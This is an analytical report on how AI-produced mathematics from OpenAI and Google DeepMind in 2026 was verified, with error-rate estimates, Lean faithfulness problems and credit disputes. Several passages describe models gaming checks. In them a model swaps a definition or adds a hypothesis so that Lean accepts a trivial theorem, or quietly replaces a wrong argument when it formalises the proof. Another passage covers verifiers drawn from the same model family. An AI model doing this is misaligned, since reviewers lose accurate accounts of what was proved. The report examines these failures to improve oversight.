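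According to 金融界, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. Leech and colleagues likewise regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. That fairly describes how mathematicians work, since many important proofs by people have needed repair after their authors first posted them. OpenAI also did well to act within a day, attach an explanation to each withdrawn paper, and promise to keep every earlier version public so that anyone can see what changed.

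### What the corrections reveal about the error rate

Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn and another 14 were revised, for a total of 17 (2.4%). These percentages are minimums, because they count only errors found within about three days. If they were the true rates, the release would be more reliable than most collections of new mathematics.

The gap between the true rate and that minimum depends on what share of the faults readers had found by then. Nobody knows this share, but the true rate is easy to calculate for any assumed value.

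| Share of faults found so far | Papers with a fatal error | Papers needing any correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 (0.4%) | 17 (2.4%) |
| 50% | 6 (0.8%) | 34 (4.7%) |
| 10% | 30 (4.2%) | 170 (23.5%) |
| 5% | 60 (8.3%) | 340 (47.1%) |

The top row is hard to believe, because readers would have had to go through hundreds of specialised papers in three days. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work through the results. The bottom row may be too pessimistic. If the formal statements match the papers' theorems, only the 420 or so papers without a Lean proof can contain a fatal error in the main theorem, and three withdrawals are 0.7% of those.

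The three withdrawals also had a single cause, so they count as only one observation of a fatal error. By the usual statistical standard, one observation is compatible with an expected number anywhere from nearly zero to more than five, not counting errors that readers had no time to find. Early readers also did not choose papers at random. They would have gone first to famous problems and their own specialities, and the papers nobody read may be better or worse than the ones they did read.

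The number of problems posed is another reason for caution, because when most attempts fail, even a low rate of wrongly accepted proofs can make a large share of the published results faulty. The model did not publish results on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, so some process separated its successes from its failures. Suppose the model wrote a plausible proof for every problem, and the process wrongly accepted one in every 100 failed attempts. About 37 of the 372 published results, or 10%, would then be faulty. If the process wrongly accepted one in 1,000 failed attempts, about four results, or 1%, would be faulty, and if it accepted one in 20, about half would be.

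This calculation probably overstates the problem. The model may have reported that it could not solve many of the 3,600 problems, as DeepMind's Aletheia did in First Proof, and Lean would have rejected false proofs of the results that OpenAI formalised. But the calculation shows that outsiders trying to estimate the error rate would benefit most from knowing how many finished proofs OpenAI or its models rejected, and why.

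Checking a random sample would give a much better estimate of the rate of fatal errors than waiting for complaints. OpenAI could draw 40 papers at random from those without a Lean proof and pay specialists to check them line by line. If the specialists found fatal errors in four, the best estimate for the whole group would be 10%, with a plausible range from about 3% to 24%. If they found none, the true rate would probably be below about 7%, provided they missed nothing. The second round of First Proof had a similar number of answers.

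### What the mathematicians had asked for

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had given OpenAI detailed public advice on how to handle it. The group's nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had commented on the unit-distance proof, and Nikhil Srivastava, one of the First Proof organisers.

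The group formed after 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's response to the declaration was the original impetus for the group. OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead. The members take no payment from OpenAI and accepted no limits on what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality.

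AGMAI's job was to advise on the release, not to referee the proofs, and it has no power over OpenAI's decisions. It asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

The group starts from an old rule in mathematics that mathematicians should understand the argument of any paper they publish, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. When a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants them to take the usual steps of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. For results that nobody yet understands, the group recommends a longer list of precautions. OpenAI followed some of these and only partly met others.

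| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did in the October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used a private model, and said it was working to release it |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
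| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing cost |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly which ones are formalised | Formalised about 42% of the main results, and warned about the rest |
| Explain how the problems were chosen, and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published the number of problems posed, about 4,000 |
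| Fund human understanding through existing nonprofit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The entry on prompts follows Leech and colleagues, who also object to calling the ten summaries "reasoning traces", since they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. Ten out of 372 is under 3%. The prompts matter for checking because they would show how much help the model had. If a prompt suggests the key idea, the claim that the model found the proof by itself is wrong, even if the proof is right. The reasoning can also show a specialist who is stuck on a step what the model was attempting there.

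OpenAI gave the total number of problems, but the failure rate is hard to interpret. The model produced results on 372 of 4,000 problems (9.3%) and full solutions to roughly 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference may reflect harder problems rather than a worse model, since a list of 4,000 may contain many harder problems than a short list does. AGMAI asked about problems "of comparable difficulty" and how the lab chose them, and this information would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

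The recommendation on citations addresses the weakness specialists had pointed out in OpenAI's August release. One of them, mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio, told Scientific American that the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper itself. He blamed publicity meant to sound as impressive as possible. AGMAI's advice that labs not treat mathematical results as marketing addresses the same danger.

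OpenAI released the manuscripts seven days after the recommendations were published, though it had also been talking to the group directly. The short interval explains some of the gaps, since finding a neutral repository or arranging grants through nonprofits could reasonably take longer than a week. But OpenAI must already have had the prompts, so publishing them should not have taken more than a week.

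### The case for publishing unread work

One of AGMAI's principles is that a lab with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. It did not ask OpenAI to keep the results secret until somebody understood them. Its survey covered a situation in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. Mathematicians could not tell which problems had been solved, so a doctoral student might spend a year on one of them.

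Early release also lets people use the sound results. Readers who want reliable results can start with the 300 that have Lean proofs, which Scientific American considered almost certain to be correct. Leech and colleagues note that a follow-up paper on the zeta result appeared within days. Holding these results back until the other 419 were ready would have delayed their use, with very little benefit to the field.

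The defence is weaker for the papers without a Lean proof. A reader who doubts a step in a human mathematician's unrefereed preprint can write to the author, who has usually spent months on the argument and knows where the difficulties lie. For most of OpenAI's papers, there may be nobody who can answer such a letter, and outsiders cannot ask the model because it is private. The reader has to reconstruct the step alone. OpenAI also has less reputation at stake in each paper than a human author does, because one bad paper among 722 would do the company almost no harm.

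The Lean label separates two groups of papers that differ in reliability, but OpenAI's warning that some of the remaining results could have issues applies equally to all 419, so it doesn't help such a reader decide which ones to trust or where to look for flaws. Labels could be more useful if they recorded whether a specialist had read the full proof, whether only another model had checked it, and which unconfirmed papers it depends on. The last of these would have shown readers that two of the withdrawn papers depended on a third.

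Many mathematicians thought that OpenAI had shifted the work of checking onto them. Constantin reports that one mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that the company had properly checked all the results. Signal Desk writes that the cost of checking "is landing on everyone else". *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times, describes a field split between excitement and alarm, with worries about peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study.

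Grading in the second round of First Proof took about a day and a half of specialist time per answer. At that rate, checking the 419 papers without a Lean proof would take one person about 645 working days, or nearly three years. The real figure is probably higher, because many of the papers are longer than the First Proof answers and some depend on others. At three hours each, the 372 results took the model the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 47 days of continuous running, and it could work on many problems at once.

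At an assumed fee of $1,000 a day, 645 days of expert time would cost $645,000, which may well exceed the cost of the computing but is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Split among 100 specialists, the work would take each of them between one and two weeks. Finding the specialists would be harder, because each paper needs someone from a particular branch of mathematics, and these people have other work and must agree to take this on.

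OpenAI could also have released the papers in stages. It could have published the 300 formalised results at once, with a list of the other problems it believed the model had solved, and added each remaining paper once a specialist or Lean had checked it. Students would have known which problems were at risk, and the sign error would probably have been found in private. This would not have satisfied everyone, because publishing a list of claims without proofs is close to what OpenAI had done in September, and AGMAI accepts that formalisation sometimes takes too long to wait for. But a delay of some weeks for the less certain papers seems small when many of the problems had been open for decades.

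Checking the papers would not answer the medallists' objection, which would apply even if all 722 were free of errors. They published their declaration almost four weeks before anyone found the sign error. Mathematicians can use Lean to establish that a theorem is true without learning why, or which ideas in the proof would be useful elsewhere. AGMAI tries to address this by making labs responsible for ensuring that people come to understand the results, while insisting that mathematicians direct that work. Its members also warned that research on private models could create a "two-tier system", in which labs get ahead of the rest of the field.

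This disagreement has practical consequences for OpenAI, which relies on the goodwill of the people who can check its papers. On 7 October an association of professional mathematicians, formed to protect the subject from AI, said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and called the release a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao reposted the statement, according to 金融界. Two weeks later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and recommended lasting partnerships with industry, as long as the mathematical community guides them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for experts to guide how formal libraries are built, and for universities to give credit for this kind of work. If specialists stop working with OpenAI, it will have to rely more heavily on Lean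 and on other models to check its next release.

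## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Two of OpenAI's releases in 2026 came with a Lean proof of every main result. The first, on 1 August, contained ten results on long-standing problems. The second, on 8 September, was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Lean verified the formal theorems, but outsiders then argued over whether those theorems matched the published ones and whose ideas the proofs had used.

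### The work that Lean took over

An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the arguments for the ten results. OpenAI put the total computing cost at roughly $2,000. Staff turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean.

This changed what specialists had to do first. In May, Daniel Litt and other number theorists had to check the unit-distance proof themselves before anyone could rely on it. In August, the computer scientist Henry Yuen received a draft of a theorem that improved on his own. He had shown in 2016 that when two players play many copies of a quantum game at once, their chance of winning them all falls at a polynomial rate. Under the new theorem, the chance falls exponentially. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean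 version, but that he would need time to digest it.

Lean saves the most labour on long proofs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is that a three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity, where the smooth solution breaks down, in finite time. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it in another 17. A reader of Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compared this with an estimate of 132,800 person-hours to formalise the proof by hand, or roughly 70 years of full-time work. The reader reckoned that OpenAI's computing cost about a tenth as much as the human labour would have.

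The checker itself can have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers. The file exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. The developers pushed a fix one hour after somebody reported the fault, according to their account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian. A lab can guard against such faults by rerunning its proofs on the corrected version of Lean and on a second, independently written checker.

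### From claim to verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* separates three things that are easy to confuse when a paper is labelled "verified in Lean". The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what the computer checks, which in Lean is a formal statement, the definitions it uses and a proof. The verdict is the tool's report, such as "proof accepted". If the checker is reliable, the verdict is correct about the artefact, but somebody still has to establish that the artefact matches the claim.

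A changed definition can alter what a theorem means without altering how it reads. Suppose a model sets out to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by 2. The Lean file first has to define a prime, which is a number n greater than 1 such that no d between 1 and n divides n. The model swaps two symbols and writes instead that n divides no d between 1 and n. Every n greater than 1 meets that condition, because a number cannot divide a smaller positive number, so 9 and 100 now count as "primes". The model proves in a line or two that infinitely many "primes" p have a "prime" p + 2, and Lean correctly accepts the proof. The final theorem reads as it should, so a reviewer will notice the mistake only by reading the definition or trying it on a number like 9.

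An added hypothesis can cause the same problem. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the model adds the condition that n − 3 is prime, the theorem follows at once, because n = 3 + (n − 3). Many numbers satisfy this condition, including 8 and 10, so a reviewer who checks only that some number satisfies the hypotheses will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to compare each formal hypothesis with those in the paper.

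Mistakes of this sort are common. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* (梦晨, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, mentions an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including counterexamples and empty theorems, all in files that had passed the machine check. Using a second AI to compare meanings has also failed. When Meta tried to formalise 26 textbooks, other AI systems did most of that comparison. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of its target statements as formalised, but he could not find one without a fatal error.

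*Trust, but verify* also distinguishes two degrees of faithfulness. An artefact is statement-faithful if it establishes the claim with the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion, down to every number. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for a mathematician who only wants to use a theorem, but one who wants to know whether the written proof is right needs argument-faithfulness too.

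The usual way of translating a prose proof into Lean does little to preserve its argument. In the process Bastounis and colleagues describe, the model keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts some proof of the target theorem. Lean will never accept a faithful translation of a wrong argument, so the model has to replace the argument. They tested this by giving ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², whereas the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write that argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The Lean proof established the theorem, but the prose proof was still wrong.

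### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version

OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalisations of the results in the Navier–Stokes paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the formalisations with the paper and reported two differences.

One is Lemma 8.6, which inverts a differential operator on functions of two periodic variables. It bounds the output's derivatives up to order m using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5.

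The difference comes from how each proof sums a series. Both split the input into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid, where |k| is the distance from the origin. Undoing the operator can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|^m. If the input has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m + 4), so the product is at most a constant times 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at a distance of about r is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses terms of size 1/|k|⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative. A reader who accepts the bound on the enlargement can confirm the paper's stronger estimate by hand, but this part of the Lean code does not establish it.

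The other difference is in a step towards proving that two solutions of the constructed problem have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities within a region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper uses a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof needs only an easier fact about that operation. However, the Lean bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare, so the Lean statement is different but not clearly weaker.

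Neither difference casts doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows it to be correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. They argue that referees should read the prose, which runs to more than 120 pages, as carefully as any other paper. Mathematicians can rely on Lean when they use the main theorem in later work, but if they use Lemma 8.6 with its four derivatives, they are relying on an argument that only human readers or other AI systems can have checked.

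They found these differences by careful manual comparison, which they describe as very time-consuming. They also asked ChatGPT about each passage, and it reported both mismatches in a little over three minutes each. The questions were leading, since they named the lemma or equation and stated the concern. Still, before publication, OpenAI could have asked its own models a similar question about every numbered result in the paper, had people confirm the answers, and listed the results that Lean had not checked as written.

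### Human readings of the August results

The largest organised attempt to read the prose proofs of the ten August results came from outside OpenAI. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments, one to three for each result. None of them identified a confirmed substantive error in a main result that held up under further scrutiny.

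The assessments differ in depth, and the two researchers do not claim that anyone has reconstructed all ten proofs. One reviewer of the result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture recommended major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. The two researchers organised the project and contributed to the reviews, so they were partly summarising their own work. Later research gives some of the results stronger support. For example, OpenAI proved that a problem about finding the nearest point in a lattice is hard even to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400), where n is the dimension. Another researcher has since raised that factor to nearly n^(1/8). If the two theorems use matching definitions and assumptions, the stronger one implies OpenAI's.

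Early reviewers of the quantum games proof seemed to have found a serious mistake, a reversed condition in one lemma. The lemma concerns the players' average chance of losing the remaining games, given that they have won a certain set of games. In the PDF, a bar over a symbol marks a loss. The software that extracted the text dropped the bar, so the reviewers read the condition as one about winning. Their objection was mathematically plausible for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. They withdrew it after looking at the typeset page, and the lemma needed no repair.

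The reviewers checked something other than what the paper stated, which is the same kind of mistake as an unfaithful formalisation. The Lean proof could not have settled the matter by itself, since it might have proved the theorem without that lemma. Before acting on a reported error, a lab should take a minute to compare each disputed formula with the original page, especially if an AI reviewer worked from extracted text.

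### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

The most direct challenge to the meaning of a Lean statement concerned OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. Every group has an associated structure called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that different groups cannot share an algebra if they both have two properties, known as ICC and property (T). ICC means that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are its counterparts elsewhere in the group. Property (T) is a form of rigidity. OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and share one algebra.

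The day after the announcement, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas posted a paper arguing that the counterexample fails. According to 梦晨, Nielsen traced the construction through about 37,000 lines of Lean code and concluded that one of the groups is not ICC and lacks property (T). He left open three explanations. The code might define property (T) incorrectly, it might prove the properties for only part of the group, or the group in the code might differ from the one in the accompanying description. He also wrote his objections in Lean, and that code compiled.

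Lean accepts both files, so its check cannot settle which side is right. Barring a bug in the checker, two accepted proofs cannot contradict each other about the same group under the same definitions. At least one file must therefore be about something other than what its author describes, and a person has to read the definitions to find out which.

There are good reasons to doubt Nielsen's conclusion. He had not independently checked a second group in the construction and acknowledged that it might well be ICC. Murray and von Neumann showed that a group's algebra alone determines whether the group is ICC, so if the second group is ICC and the two algebras are the same, the first group must be ICC too. Nielsen would then have to show that the algebras differ or that the code defines something wrongly. He had not established which of his explanations was right. One assessment of this result,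 in Sienicki and Sienicki's project, found the main construction sound.

Two other counterexamples, neither of which depends on OpenAI's proof, also show that the conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gave one, found at about the same time with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, presents the other in about ten pages and proves directly that both of its groups have the required properties. MathWorld's entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* treats the question as settled and credits OpenAI's infinite family.

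OpenAI does not appear to have answered Nielsen publicly. His abstract was still circulating on 13 September, when the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted its closing sentence, "The conjecture remains open." The other counterexamples contradict that sentence, but they do not reproduce OpenAI's stronger theorem about an infinite family. Confidence that the Lean version of that theorem matches the published claim therefore still rests on the Lean definitions and a single favourable assessment. A specialist could settle this part of the dispute without reading most of the 37,000 lines, by checking whether the file defines the groups, the algebra and the two properties in the standard way.

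### Credit for earlier ideas

Some specialists who accepted the August theorems objected to how OpenAI presented them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two complaints about failures at different stages of publication.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the paper itself. One of the ten results improves the best estimate of how tightly equal balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as original, although Miller and a collaborator had published it in 2016.

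Another result proves that non-sofic groups exist. These are groups that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. The key step of the proof combines ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. In this case, Francesco Fournier-Facio blamed the publicity rather than the paper. The announcement said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, which the two earlier papers show was wrong.

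OpenAI changed the wording of the announcement. Its spokesperson said the company would also make small updates to the paper that week, and called this standard academic practice. Updating the paper is a reasonable way to add a missing citation, but it does not explain how the argument came to appear without one. Miller thought the problem was systematic. OpenAI had already had a warning in May, when Melanie Matchett Wood raised a similar objection to the unit-distance proof.

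Sienicki and Sienicki suggest distinguishing the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement as advertised. Their reviewers considered the result on computing the permanent, a quantity similar to a determinant, very likely to be correct. But they noted that its general methods were already established, and that the new part was the constructions that made those methods work for this problem. A lab would need a specialist to separate the new from the established, but once that distinction is in the paper, any careful employee can check whether it is also in the press release.

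It is harder to tell whether the model learned an idea from somebody's unpublished work. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, later asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the non-sofic result. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he called OpenAI's answer misleading, and that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

A similar dispute followed the Navier–Stokes announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related research, asked whether private material from his use of OpenAI's tools had played a role. OpenAI denied accessing his specific data during the project, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different. But the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from his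 use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders can compare published proofs, but they cannot check whether his data was used, because only OpenAI can search its training data.

### What a person still has to read

To know what a Lean file proves, a reader needs to read the formal statement, the definitions it relies on and the list of axioms (the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof). The reader can skip the proof itself.

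| What to read | What can go wrong | A quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | It has an extra hypothesis or a weaker conclusion | Translate it literally into plain words and compare it with the paper |
| Definitions | A familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning | Try each definition on examples with known answers |
| Axioms | The file assumes something it should prove | Ask Lean to list every axiom the theorem uses |

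The last test also exposes gaps in a proof, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and then lists it among the proof's axioms. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the main files for the August results contain no such gaps and use only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI also supplied an index of the 12 main formal statements, so a reviewer could start with those and their definitions instead of 249 pages of mathematics. The repository gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that at release it recorded a review by AI but none by outside specialists.

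How much someone must read to check a statement depends mostly on its definitions. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem fits on one line and needs little beyond whole numbers and powers. The Connes theorem needs definitions of von Neumann algebras, property (T) and the groups involved. A lab without a specialist in that area may not recognise a wrong definition, even one only a few lines long.

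Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, makes the important lines easier to find. A person states the theorem in a short separate file, and the tool confirms that the larger proof establishes exactly that statement using only the standard axioms. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes its use on the unit-distance proof, where the short file relies only on Lean's standard mathematical library, so a reviewer can ignore any misleading names or definitions elsewhere in the code.

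*Trust, but verify* proposes a fuller procedure. Staff fix the wording of each claim before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed with an easier one. An auditor is then given only the claim, the source and the finished artefact. The auditor translates the artefact back into words, and changes one hypothesis or constant at a time to see whether the check still passes. The result gets one of five labels: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. The Navier–Stokes theorem would probably be labelled "proof changed", and Lemma 8.6 "statement changed". Readers would learn much more from these labels than from a note that the paper had a Lean proof.

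Some decisions have to go back to the author. In a small demonstration, the framework's designers tested the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Their system split the claim into two versions. Lean disproved the one in which 0.37 is exact and proved the one in which it is rounded. Only the author knows which version they meant. The demonstration covered two claims and did not include the audit stage, so it does not measure how many mismatches the full procedure would catch. The same AI wrote the code for all the tools, so it could have misread a claim in the same way each time.

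Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every such ambiguity. In one of their examples, an author defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every n, no such number exists. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation still compiles. No program can decide in general whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and deciding in general whether such a number exists is harder still. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it does not prevent a specialist from judging a particular definition. A specialist could recognise most of the mismatches described above once the two versions were side by side.

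For the October release, this would mean reading the formal statements of the main results that have Lean proofs, about 42% of the total. These results come from most areas of mathematics. Reading their statements would be a substantial job, but far smaller than refereeing the papers, and OpenAI could divide it among specialists who each read the few statements in their own field.

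## Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems

In December 2025, two months after OpenAI's retracted post about ten Erdős problems, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website still listed as open. The team that checked the output believes four of the answers were both right and new. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) also reported how many answers failed at each stage of checking, and they emphasized those figures on Terence Tao's advice.

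### From 700 problems to four new answers

Aletheia writes and checks its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean. A generator drafts a solution and a verifier checks it for flaws. If the flaws are small, a reviser repairs the draft and the verifier checks it again. If they are serious, the generator starts over. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches its limit on attempts.

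All three parts use Google's Gemini models, so the verifier belongs to the same model family as the AI whose work it checks. Feng, Trinh and colleagues write in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that a model could often spot mistakes in its own solution once it could no longer see its working. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

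The sweep took a week. The table follows the answers from there.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | | 100% |
| Answers that the verifier passed | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 94.3% | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 20.6% | 1.9% |
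| Apparently new | 4 | 30.8% | 0.6% |

The verifier held back answers to 488 problems, counting those on which the agent gave up. Another 137 wrong answers got through, so the verifier stopped at most 488 of 625 wrong answers, or 78%, assuming that every answer it held back was wrong. Because so few of Aletheia's answers were sound, the wrong ones that got through outnumbered the technically correct ones by more than two to one. The same detection rate would be respectable if most of the answers had been sound.

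Tests on problems with known answers would not have prepared the lab for this. On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which scored 96%. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Those tests apparently used a slightly newer base model than the sweep did, but a few months of progress is unlikely to explain a drop from 82% to 31.5%. Open problems are harder, and nobody has edited their wording to ensure that each has one clear answer.

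### Right answers to the wrong question

An answer is technically correct if it solves the problem under some valid reading of the wording, and meaningfully correct if it settles what Erdős intended to ask. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 were not meaningfully correct, often because an unintended reading made the problem trivial.

Problem 75 shows how hard the difference can be to see. A graph is a collection of points with lines between some of them. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. As worded on the website, the problem was whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every large finite piece of it contains a big set of points with no lines between them. In a piece with n points, a big set has more than n^(1 − ε) points, where ε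 is any fixed positive number and n is large enough.

Aletheia used a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson, which shows that some graphs need ℵ₁ colours although their finite pieces need very few. In a suitable graph of this kind, any piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Points of the same colour have no lines between them, and the most common colour covers at least n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3) points. For large n, this is more than n^(1 − ε), as the problem required.

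The proof is correct, but it solves a misstated problem. Erdős had meant to ask about graphs with only ℵ₁ points. He stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper and elsewhere, but one of his 1995 papers omitted this condition, and the website copied that version accurately. The DeepMind team learned this only by consulting outside experts. A reviewer who compared the proof with the website, or even with the 1995 paper, would have found that they matched. A reviewer of a Lean version would also have found a match, because the prose statement lacked the condition too.

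Most of the 50 misreadings arose in a more ordinary way, because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses and it had to guess what ambiguous terms meant. For instance, a convolution combines the values of two functions at pairs of numbers that either add up to n or multiply to n, depending on the field. Putting the site's definitions in the prompt would have been easy and might have prevented many of these misreadings, though it would not have helped with problem 75.

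### The people who did the grading

The paper lists only university or research institute affiliations for most of its mathematical contributors, 14 people in all, so Google DeepMind relied on people outside the company for much of its capacity to check the results.

Most of the graders did not specialise in the areas they were judging. The team had them work fast and accepted some unreliable verdicts so that a smaller group of specialists would get a list short enough to read carefully. That list had 27 candidates. The team eventually marked 63 answers technically correct, so the graders had presumably set aside many valid proofs that did not solve the intended problem. When the specialists were satisfied that a proof was right but could not tell whether it was new, they asked people outside the project. Feng and colleagues thank Bloom, Tao, Daniel Litt and Lambie-Hanson, among others.

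Specialists did not always agree on correctness either. Problem 1051 is to determine whether a certain infinite sum, built from a very fast-growing sequence of whole numbers, must be irrational. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer accepted it, but the fifth marked it incorrect because an important step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without further argument. They still disagreed after debating it, so the team published the answer from a different run of the agent. Kevin Barreto, one of the team's mathematicians, has since formalised the published solution in Lean.

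All four answers that the team counts as new needed some correction by hand. The answer to problem 652 cited a theorem that the team could not find, and took the wrong exponents from a similar theorem that does exist. The published answer to problem 1051 had a small error in an inequality. For problems 654 and 1040, Aletheia also gave wrong answers to other versions or parts of the question, and the team cut those answers.

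The four answers are also modest. Problem 654 asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have close to n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half of the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs. From a point on one line, the two points in each pair on the other line are equally far away, so the n/2 points there give only n/4 distances. The other points on its own line add fewer than n/2, so the total is below 3n/4. This answers the question as worded on the website. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement, so the team calls its solution partial.

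The team's experts judged that none of the four answers would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* rates the novelty of three of them as negligible and that of the answer to 1051 as minor. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), DeepMind's public announcement, printed those ratings alongside the claim of four solved questions, so readers could see that the company wasn't presenting them as major advances.

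### The search for earlier solutions

The team spent the most time and effort on the last stage, checking whether each correct answer addressed the intended problem and whether anyone had already published it. The paper does not report how many hours this took.

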